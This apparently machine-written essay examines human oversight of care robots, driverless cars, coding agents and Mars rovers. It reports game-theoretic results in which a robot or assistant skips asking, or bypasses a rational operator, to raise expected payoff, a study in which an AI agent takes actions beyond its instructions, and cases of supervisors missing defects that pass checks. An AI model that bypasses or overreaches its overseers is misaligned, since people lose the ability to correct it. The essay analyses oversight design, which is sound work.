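The robot could ask the operator first, but interrupting her would lower the score by 100 points. If she treats the question as routine, her estimate will stay at 30% and she will still approve. The robot would lose the points and change nothing, so it doesn't ask, and the stack probably topples. This happens even though both want the same outcome and the operator reasons correctly from what she knows. As in the Oversight Game, she can't overrule a robot that acts without asking.

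The remedy is an understanding between them that the robot asks only when it has detected danger. A question then raises her estimate from 30% to 100%, and she stops the grasp, which avoids a loss of 840 in exchange for a loss of 100. The robot can't be sure she will stop it, because some operators in the model would accept the grasp either way. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that she would object is above 100/840, or about 12%. That threshold doesn't depend on her initial 30% estimate. She needs to believe that the robot asks only when it has a reason, but she doesn't need to know anything about shelf brackets.

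She can keep that belief despite some needless questions, but how many depends on how rare the danger is. If the robot always asks about failing shelves, a question still raises her estimate above 34% as long as the robot asks about no more than 84% of the sound ones. If only one shelf in a hundred were failing, that limit would drop to about 2%. Serious dangers in a home are also rare, so a spouse who is asked about every cardigan may not answer carefully when the robot asks about a fall.

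Over repeated rounds, the operator can also learn from what happens. A dangerous grasp causes a visible accident 90% of the time, so she usually learns to stop that kind of grasp after one accident. She learns more slowly when outcomes are less obvious. Tong proves that the average number of rounds she needs lies between L/η and (L + M)/η, where L is how far her belief has to move, η is how far an average outcome moves it, and M is the furthest a single outcome can move it towards danger, all measured in log-odds.

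Suppose the patient's spouse thinks there is a 10% chance that the way the robot lifts the patient from his chair strains his back, and would intervene if that estimate rose above 34%. The patient wakes up sore on 30% of mornings if the lift is harmful and on 10% if it is not. If the lift is harmful, the spouse will need between 10 and 17 mornings on average to reach 34%, and the robot will repeat the harmful lift before each of those mornings.

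The robot can speed this up by asking each time, even while the operator ignores it. In this version of the model, she decides whether to step in before she sees the question, so the first warning comes too late. From the next round onwards, she takes it into account and steps in whenever the robot asks. This works only if she already knows that the robot asks whenever there is danger and only then, and the model doesn't cover how a family would learn that about a new robot. It also leaves out lasting damage, such as a patient's back injury, because every round starts afresh.

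### When neither side knows everything

In the off-switch game, a robot defers to a rational person because that person knows whether the action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is installed, and the robot (here a software assistant) knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. The four combinations of system and code are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is worth 0.

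| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. A person with version 1.0 expects −1 and refuses, while one with version 2.0 expects +2 and approves, so the average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the person can infer from a request that the code is modern and answer correctly. The average then rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best arrangement, the assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person with identical goals half the time, including when the person would have been right to refuse.

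Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waited when the person could see only the first digit of the version number. When the person could see the whole number, the best arrangement had the assistant wait only half the time. The pair's average result rose from 1 to 1.33, so the person was better off despite having less control.

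If the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can always defer without losing anything. For the deletion code, that takes one word. A care robot with months of observations of a patient's gait has to summarise them, and Garber and colleagues prove that when messages are limited, allowing one more message can turn an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does. Shared goals are therefore not enough to guarantee deference in a home. Designers who want that guarantee have to impose deference as a rule and accept the resulting loss, which is 0.75 points in the file example.

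### Watching for rare faults

A good robot gives its operator little to correct, which makes the occasional fault hard to notice. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little was happening. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Designers also tend to automate a decision because a machine makes it better than the operator does, and then ask the operator to check it.

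Bainbridge points out that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. A care robot that steadied a patient a little more each week would keep his walks looking normal while his balance got worse. The robot should therefore report how much support it gives him as well as whether he falls.

Later experiments with simulated cars support the point about attention. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people monitor the road for 40 minutes while the car drove itself. Participants in these experiments had to distinguish vehicles stopped dangerously at junctions, which the automation could not detect, from those stopped safely, according to KTTZ, a Texas radio station. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning and reacted more slowly, as Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take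 the stress out of driving?* (2018) reported. In a follow-up, participants' response to hazards fell by as much as 21% over 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019).

Researchers explain the decline differently. Greenlee's participants found the monitoring demanding and stressful, and Greenlee told KTTZ that the high demand on attention caused the decline. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, emphasise monotony and having too little to do. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* measured brain responses and found an early drop in attention because the task seemed easy, and a later one from fatigue, which occurred with or without automation. The cause matters for design because a simpler display would help an overloaded operator but could make a bored one less attentive.

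People can also miss faults in a machine's work even when they check it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people supervising an AI coding agent. People readily saw that the work was faulty when a defect made a check fail visibly, but when the checks passed despite a defect, they often missed it and remained highly confident, because they ran generic tests or misread the evidence. In an earlier set of interviews, one user described no longer checking once the system seemed to be doing a good job. The lapsed exercise sessions would be a similarly silent defect, since no alarm goes off when a robot fails to ask a question.

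### Taking over at short notice

An alarm helps only if the person can respond in time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles about cars that drive themselves but hand control back when they reach their limits. In one large analysis it cites, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to make their first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A minority of drivers take much longer than the rest, so a car that allows only the average time will leave some drivers unprepared. In one experiment, younger drivers responded in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

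A longer warning usually helps, but drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long this driver will need in this situation and add a margin. That might work for a driver in the front seat, but a patient who loses his balance hits the floor in about a second, too soon for a spouse in the next room to help, however good the prediction is.

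These figures also measure when a driver starts to act, but understanding the situation can take far longer. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act sooner must rely on minimal information. A spouse who has let the robot run the household for months is in much the same position when it suddenly asks whether to change the care plan.

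### Remote help for driverless cars

Driverless taxis are an example of a small staff answering questions from many machines. When a car run by Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, is unsure, it sends a question to a remote assistance agent and may accept or reject the advice. The agents don't watch the cars continuously or steer them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one person for about 43 vehicles, or somewhat fewer if part of the fleet is parked.

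On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

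More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled during the power cut, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) in its account of a city hearing in March 2026. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give its ratio of operators to vehicles or to say when it would have more capacity. The figures it had published two weeks earlier don't show how many people were on duty during the power cut.

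A system that usually copes can fail suddenly when many cars ask for help at once. As a rough estimate, suppose an agent needs 30 seconds for each answer, so that 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute. If 3,000 cars each ask once an hour, they send 50 requests a minute and rarely have to wait. If 1,500 cars ask at once, the last one waits almost 11 minutes, and by then the first may need help again at its next junction. The network delay of 150 to 250 milliseconds that Waymo reports adds almost nothing to this wait. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

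A power cut can also stop a robot's questions from reaching anyone. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out cellular networks too. A company that supervised home robots remotely would face a worse version of this problem, because every robot in a district might need help when the power failed, and many of the patients would need help too. A spouse supervising one robot has only that robot to attend to, but has nobody to take over at night.

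Fast answers can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a Waymo car that passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies the office questioned had claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. KnowNo's guarantee would not cover such a case because it assumes that people answer correctly. None of the companies would disclose how often people help their cars, so outsiders can't tell how close each one is to running out of staff. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants regulators to set rules for such remote help.

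### Asking less and waiting safely

After the power cut, Waymo began to give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In effect, this relieved the operators by moving some of their decisions to the cars. That seems reasonable for a situation the cars had already handled thousands of times. It would be harder to justify for a care robot that asks about tablets, because each household is different and mistakes may go unnoticed.

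A machine can also save people's time by choosing better when to ask for help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review 39.2% of the time and the other 29.6%, about a quarter less. A family choosing between two robots would want to know how often each needs review to reach a given reliability, as well as how often it succeeds alone.

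The timing of a robot's questions also matters. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a software agent that, before it begins, checks a plan for unresolved choices with serious consequences. It asks about them before starting any work that depends on the answers. A care robot could similarly ask the spouse at breakfast, when there is time to think, what to do if the patient refuses his bath, instead of waiting until he is already standing in the bathroom.

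Operators will still be unable to answer some questions right away, so the robot needs a safe state to wait in. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, calls a system that plans for human help "strong" if it always stays in a safe state, even when people respond late or make mistakes. The Mars rover Curiosity, for example, enters a safe mode when something looks wrong, keeps its battery charged and waits for engineers. Zilberstein proposes that planners should prioritize avoiding dead ends, where the task can't be completed even with human help, over finishing efficiently. The definition assumes that somebody eventually answers, which is true for a Mars rover but may not be when the person expected to answer is a patient's spouse who has collapsed.

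Stopping can also endanger other people. The stalled taxis blocked an ambulance, and according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some blocked one another. Remote staff who treat each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because one car has to move before the next can.

Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Where a failure takes only seconds, the automatic response has to be reliable. If nobody can build a reliable response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. A care robot can put down the laundry and wait hours for an answer, but it should start lifting a patient out of the bath only if it can finish or reverse the lift without an answer from anyone. Otherwise, a person should do the lift.

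### Reviewing a plan beforehand

Reviewing a strategy in advance avoids most of the problems with reaction times and long periods of monitoring. The therapist can spend an hour on a three-month plan, question the family and call the pharmacist. The plan is still difficult to understand, and an early approval may rest on assumptions that later prove false.

Software engineers already review AI agents' plans, with mixed results. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a system called HULA, whose users approved 82% of the coding plans it generated, but notes that approval doesn't show how carefully anyone read them. Interviews with experienced developers found that they rarely monitored agents live. Some treated the plan as a stand-in for what the agent had done and put less effort into checking the result. A therapist who approved a plan for five exercise sessions a week might likewise assume that the sessions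 had taken place.

People may also put off decisions that an advance review is supposed to settle. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. One group approved or refused each action as it came up. Another first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. A third left the decisions to a second AI model.

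The people who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's excessive actions than those who judged every action live. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. A person approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them. The three arrangements differed in several ways, so the study can't show why people with rules approved more. Their rules also covered broad categories, whereas a therapist would judge a specific plan for someone she knows. No study here compares the two kinds of review for a physical robot over months.

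The evidence favours reviewing strategy in advance, provided that the plan is in a form people can check. *Waypoint* argues that plans should state their assumptions and what would count as success, because a list of steps doesn't show the reviewer which ones rest on guesses. A care plan might say that the patient will do standing exercises five times a week, assuming he can stand unsupported for 30 seconds. If he fails to stand that long on two consecutive mornings, the robot stops the exercises and calls the therapist. The robot then does the continuous watching, which people do badly, and the therapist makes a decision she has had time to prepare for.

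The reviewer's attention also needs checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks, tracking whether they spend less time on each review, and planting known errors to see whether they catch them. It also advises against giving oversight to someone who benefits from approving, so a spouse who would enjoy a quieter house may be a poor choice of reviewer. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a machine's failures would make operators distrust it. Planting errors only in draft plans would reduce that risk, if the therapist knew about the practice and the robot could not act on the drafts. For example, a draft might prescribe standing exercises for a patient who could no longer stand. If the therapist approved it, the family would know to get a second opinion before relying on her review.

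## Whether robots need long-range planning of their own

Reviewing a robot's three-month plan takes a lot of care, so people could write the plan themselves and have the robot plan only a short way ahead. They would then not have to work out what the robot planned to do months later. How much less useful this makes the robot depends on how often a good next step looks pointless without considering later steps, and on whether people can recognize its value when the robot can't.

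### Preparations that pay off later

Suppose the patient has been dizzy, and the robot has to find out whether his blood pressure falls when he stands. It can ask him how he feels, which takes one point of effort, but his answers point to the right conclusion only 51% of the time. Or it can charge a blood pressure cuff, connect to it and get him used to wearing it. These three steps take three points each and reveal nothing about his dizziness. A measurement would then answer the question for one more point, making ten in total.

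A robot that looks three steps ahead, and chooses whatever it expects to yield the most information per point, will never charge the cuff. The measurement would be the fourth step, so charging the cuff seems to use points without yielding any information, while a question yields at least a little. Starting from even odds, the robot would need more than 5,000 answers on average to become 99% sure. A robot that looked four steps ahead would foresee the measurement and prepare for it. But if one more preparation were needed, such as ordering a cuff that fits, the measurement would be too many steps away for that robot as well.

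Hassoon and Dredze (2026) prove in *Capability-Gated Planning* that every planner with a fixed horizon has this problem. However many steps the planner looks ahead, some task requires one more, and the planner's cost on that task can exceed the lowest possible cost by an arbitrarily large factor. The factor grows as the direct clue gets weaker, because the short-sighted route costs more while the preparations cost the same.

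Tests of this idea used simulated circuits with hidden parts. A planner could take weak readings from outside or build tools to reach inside. When a circuit required two tools, a planner that maximised immediate information solved none of 100 circuits within its budget and never built a tool. A planner that took missing tools into account solved all 100 using less than a third of the budget. In another test, with planning horizons of one to five steps, planners succeeded only when the horizon was longer than the chain of tools. When the outside readings were informative enough, though, the planner that maximised immediate information solved every circuit without building anything.

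Lengthening the horizon can remedy short-sighted planning, but the search grows rapidly. With 11 actions available, a full search examined 135 possibilities when looking two steps ahead, 1,571 at three and 18,661 at four. Hassoon and Dredze's own planner avoids most of that work by starting from the question. It lists the tools an answer requires, adds up the cost of the missing ones, and compares the total with the cost of relying on direct clues.

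The theorem covers only planners that give preparations no value of their own. Under MONA, a therapist could supply that value by approving the charging of the cuff, but the robot would miss useful steps whose purpose she couldn't see. Nobody knows how common such steps are in a home. Hassoon and Dredze designed their tasks to expose the weakness and don't claim that long chains of preparation are common in practice.

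### Early choices that close off better ones

A short-sighted planner can also take an attractive step that rules out a better route. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, study language-model agents that score each available step by how promising it looks and take the highest-scoring one. They prove that such an agent can earn nothing in a task where another route would earn an arbitrarily large reward. Keeping several candidate routes open doesn't remove the problem, because the best route may score too low at the first step to be kept. In some tasks where scoring steps one by one earns nothing, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best route.

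In the main experiments, an agent answered questions by following links between facts in a database, and a path to the answer always existed. The researchers identified traps, links that looked best at the time but led away from the answer.

| How the agent chose | Took a trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error |
|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next step | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Several routes kept open, ranked by the same scores | 71.9% | 11.4% |
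| Short simulated lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

FLARE, the researchers' own method, normally simulates routes three steps deep and uses the results to re-evaluate the first step. It then takes only that step and plans again. The methods the researchers compared performed equally well when agents were forced to begin correctly, and all failed when agents were forced into a trap. Most of the loss in performance therefore came from the first choice.

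FLARE also helped in ALFWorld, a simulation in which an agent completes household tasks through text commands. An agent choosing step by step succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4% with only partial lookahead during the tasks. Training can evidently build much of the foresight into a policy, so a robot may still be far-sighted when its designer limits how far it searches ahead in use, if its training rewarded distant results.

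### Writing out the whole plan first

Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, found much less difference between short and long planning. They also used language models that answer questions by searching databases and documents. One version chose one operation, such as a search, at a time. The other wrote a complete plan before starting and revised it only when an operation failed.

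Across four models and five sets of questions, neither making a complete plan nor choosing one operation at a time was consistently more accurate. On one set, GPT-5-mini answered 90.1% of questions correctly with a complete plan and 91.2% step by step. The complete plan needed less than a quarter as much input text in that case, and it usually reduced input text by a half to two-thirds. Some differences in accuracy were much larger. Gemini 3 Flash scored 17 percentage points lower step by step on one set, partly because it kept repeating operations that had just failed, while a Qwen model scored about 10 points higher step by step on another.

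The two papers compared different things, although their results look contradictory because they share some question sets. In Wang and colleagues' paper, the step-by-step agent ranked links by their immediate promise, while the lookahead method tested where each link led. In Otani and colleagues' paper, the step-by-step agent could think about the whole question before every operation, while the full planner wrote its plan without trying any of it. A planner can write down many steps without finding out where they lead, so a care robot that prints a three-month schedule may have much less foresight than one that announces one activity at a time.

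### What carries over to a robot

Hassoon and Dredze's proof applies to any agent that chooses its tests in the way they describe, including a robot. It is a good reason not to assume that a planning horizon long enough for this month's tasks will suffice for next month's. They mention robot skills as something an agent might have to acquire before it can learn what it needs, but their mathematics doesn't cover skills in general.

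Traps could be worse for a robot than for a program following links, because physical actions are harder to undo. A robot that helps the patient into the bath at half past nine can't easily get him to a ten o'clock appointment. But lookahead works only if the robot can predict what its actions will do. Wang and colleagues proved their results for a world in which each action has one known outcome, and no robot can predict a patient's behavior with that certainty.

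Otani and colleagues' finding applies least to care robots. A failed database search returns nothing, which signals that the agent's plan needs revising, and the agent can easily try again. When a patient hides a tablet under his tongue, the robot gets no such signal. The researchers suggest that going step by step may be better in exploratory or very uncertain settings, and a home with a dementia patient is surely one. Their result is still useful to a therapist who wants to review a plan in advance, since it shows that a complete written plan need not reduce accuracy when the task is well defined.

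None of these experiments lasted months or let a person supply the long-term plan. They show that a lack of foresight can greatly worsen a robot's performance, but a therapist's foresight might work as well as the robot's own. We have to look at working machines for evidence about who supplies the foresight in practice.

### A language model in charge of a kitchen

In September 2026, Huh and colleagues gave OpenAI's Astra model control of a humanoid robot in a kitchen it had not seen before. Astra first directed the robot around the room to collect camera images and laser scans from viewpoints it chose. It used these images and scans to build a simulated copy of the kitchen, which served as a memory of things outside the robot's view. The robot already had skills for walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down, and opening and reaching into a drawer. Astra chose which skill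 to use and on what. It received the result of each skill, so it could change its next decision after a failure.

In one demonstration, a person asked the robot to gather the coffee bags in the middle and throw away the spoiled milk and juice cartons. The robot made repeated trips across the room while Astra kept track of what remained. In the other, a person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to fetch it and throw out a spoiled carton. The medicine was out of sight, but Astra used stored images to find the right drawer. The robot opened the drawer and handed over the medicine before dealing with the carton.

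Huh and colleagues needed no training data from that kitchen and no further training of the robot's skills. Their descriptions of the two tasks give no success rate or number of attempts, so they show that the arrangement can work but not how often. Global Times' *China unveils ‘super brain’ enabling robots to autonomously carry out long-horizon tasks* (2026) describes a similar demonstration, also shown on video rather than measured, in which a humanoid from Chengdu completed three subtasks from one instruction.

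A person still chose the goals in the kitchen, but the instructions left many decisions to Astra. If the patient with early dementia asked for medicine he had already taken, a planner that only worked out how to reach the drawer would give him a double dose.

### Planning drives on Mars

Mars missions have divided this work for much longer because of the distance from Earth. When Mars is far away, a signal takes about 20 minutes each way, so a round trip takes about 40. On one drive in December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover covered 246 metres in two and a half hours. At that speed it would travel about 65 metres before a reply could reach it, so operators on Earth can't steer it in real time.

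The rover therefore navigates the nearest stretch of ground itself. Its navigation system looks for hazards up to 50 feet (15 metres) ahead, according to Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*. People set its waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Farkas (2026) reports in *NASA's Perseverance Just Broke The Off-World Driving Record, While Mostly Steering Itself* that Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres by 11 October 2026, steering itself between waypoints for more than 90% of that distance. The earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity steered themselves for about 5% of their distance.

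Humans have thus kept control of the route even when a rover steers almost entirely on its own. Software has also helped with the longer plans. Kunze and colleagues describe how a program called MAPGEN drafted Opportunity's daily schedule, which scientists on Earth then refined.

On 8 and 10 December 2025, an AI model planned the waypoints for the first time. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover for NASA, used Claude, a model made by the company Anthropic. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describe the procedure:

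1. Engineers gave the model images from orbit, data on slopes, and what they had learned from years of driving the rover.
2. The model identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, joined ten-metre segments into a route, and revised its own waypoints.
3. Engineers ran the resulting commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.
4. They reviewed the route, made minor changes and sent it to Mars.

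The Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that the rover's drivers could afterwards use an animation of the second drive to see why it had chosen one path over others.

The engineers made one of the changes in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side, where they divided the route more precisely than the model had. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as it did Spirit in 2009. NASA JPL says that the model used the same imagery as human planners, but according to Anthropic it had not seen the ground-level pictures that showed the ripples clearly. The engineers could improve the plan because they had information that the model lacked.

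Two successful drives are too few to estimate how often the model would plan a dangerous one, and conditions for checking its plans were unusually good. The engineers had time before the drive, a detailed simulator and 28 years of institutional experience. A family checking a home robot's plans would have none of these. Engineers can simulate a wheel on a slope, but they can't use a virtual copy of a kitchen to predict whether a patient will still be able to stand after three months of seated exercises.

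### When the planner is another AI

In the kitchen and in the December drives, an AI model planned further ahead than the system that moved the robot. Shortening that system's planning horizon would not have changed the model's plan. In the patient's home, designers might train the exercise routine with MONA, but a general-purpose model that controlled how often the routine started could still reduce five sessions a week to none, even if the routine worked perfectly whenever it ran.

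A model that supplied the therapist's ratings could have the same effect. If it had learned from months of outcomes, its ratings would lead a robot that looked only one step ahead to follow the model's own strategy.

A planner that makes a decision every few seconds can pursue a goal for months if it keeps notes from one day to the next, so its speed does not reveal its horizon either. A note in March that the patient dislikes exercise could affect every choice until June. Erasing the notes would prevent this, but the robot would also forget where the medicine is. It would be better to let the planner record facts about the home freely, but let only people change the robot's goals and how often it should pursue each one. People would still have to read the notes occasionally, because a fact such as "he dislikes exercise" can have the same effect as a decision to pursue a goal less often.

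The December drives stayed under human control because engineers checked the commands before they reached the rover. That safeguard could weaken as the planner improves. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect the model to halve their route-planning time, and says that less time on planning and training will allow more drives. Vandi Verma, a roboticist at JPL, looks forward to drives of a kilometre or more with less work for operators. But the people who corrected the route near the sand ripples belonged to a team that had planned routes by hand, and successors who only review the model's routes could lose that skill, as Russell fears. JPL could have its drivers keep planning some routes themselves, and a therapist could occasionally draft a care plan before looking at the robot's.
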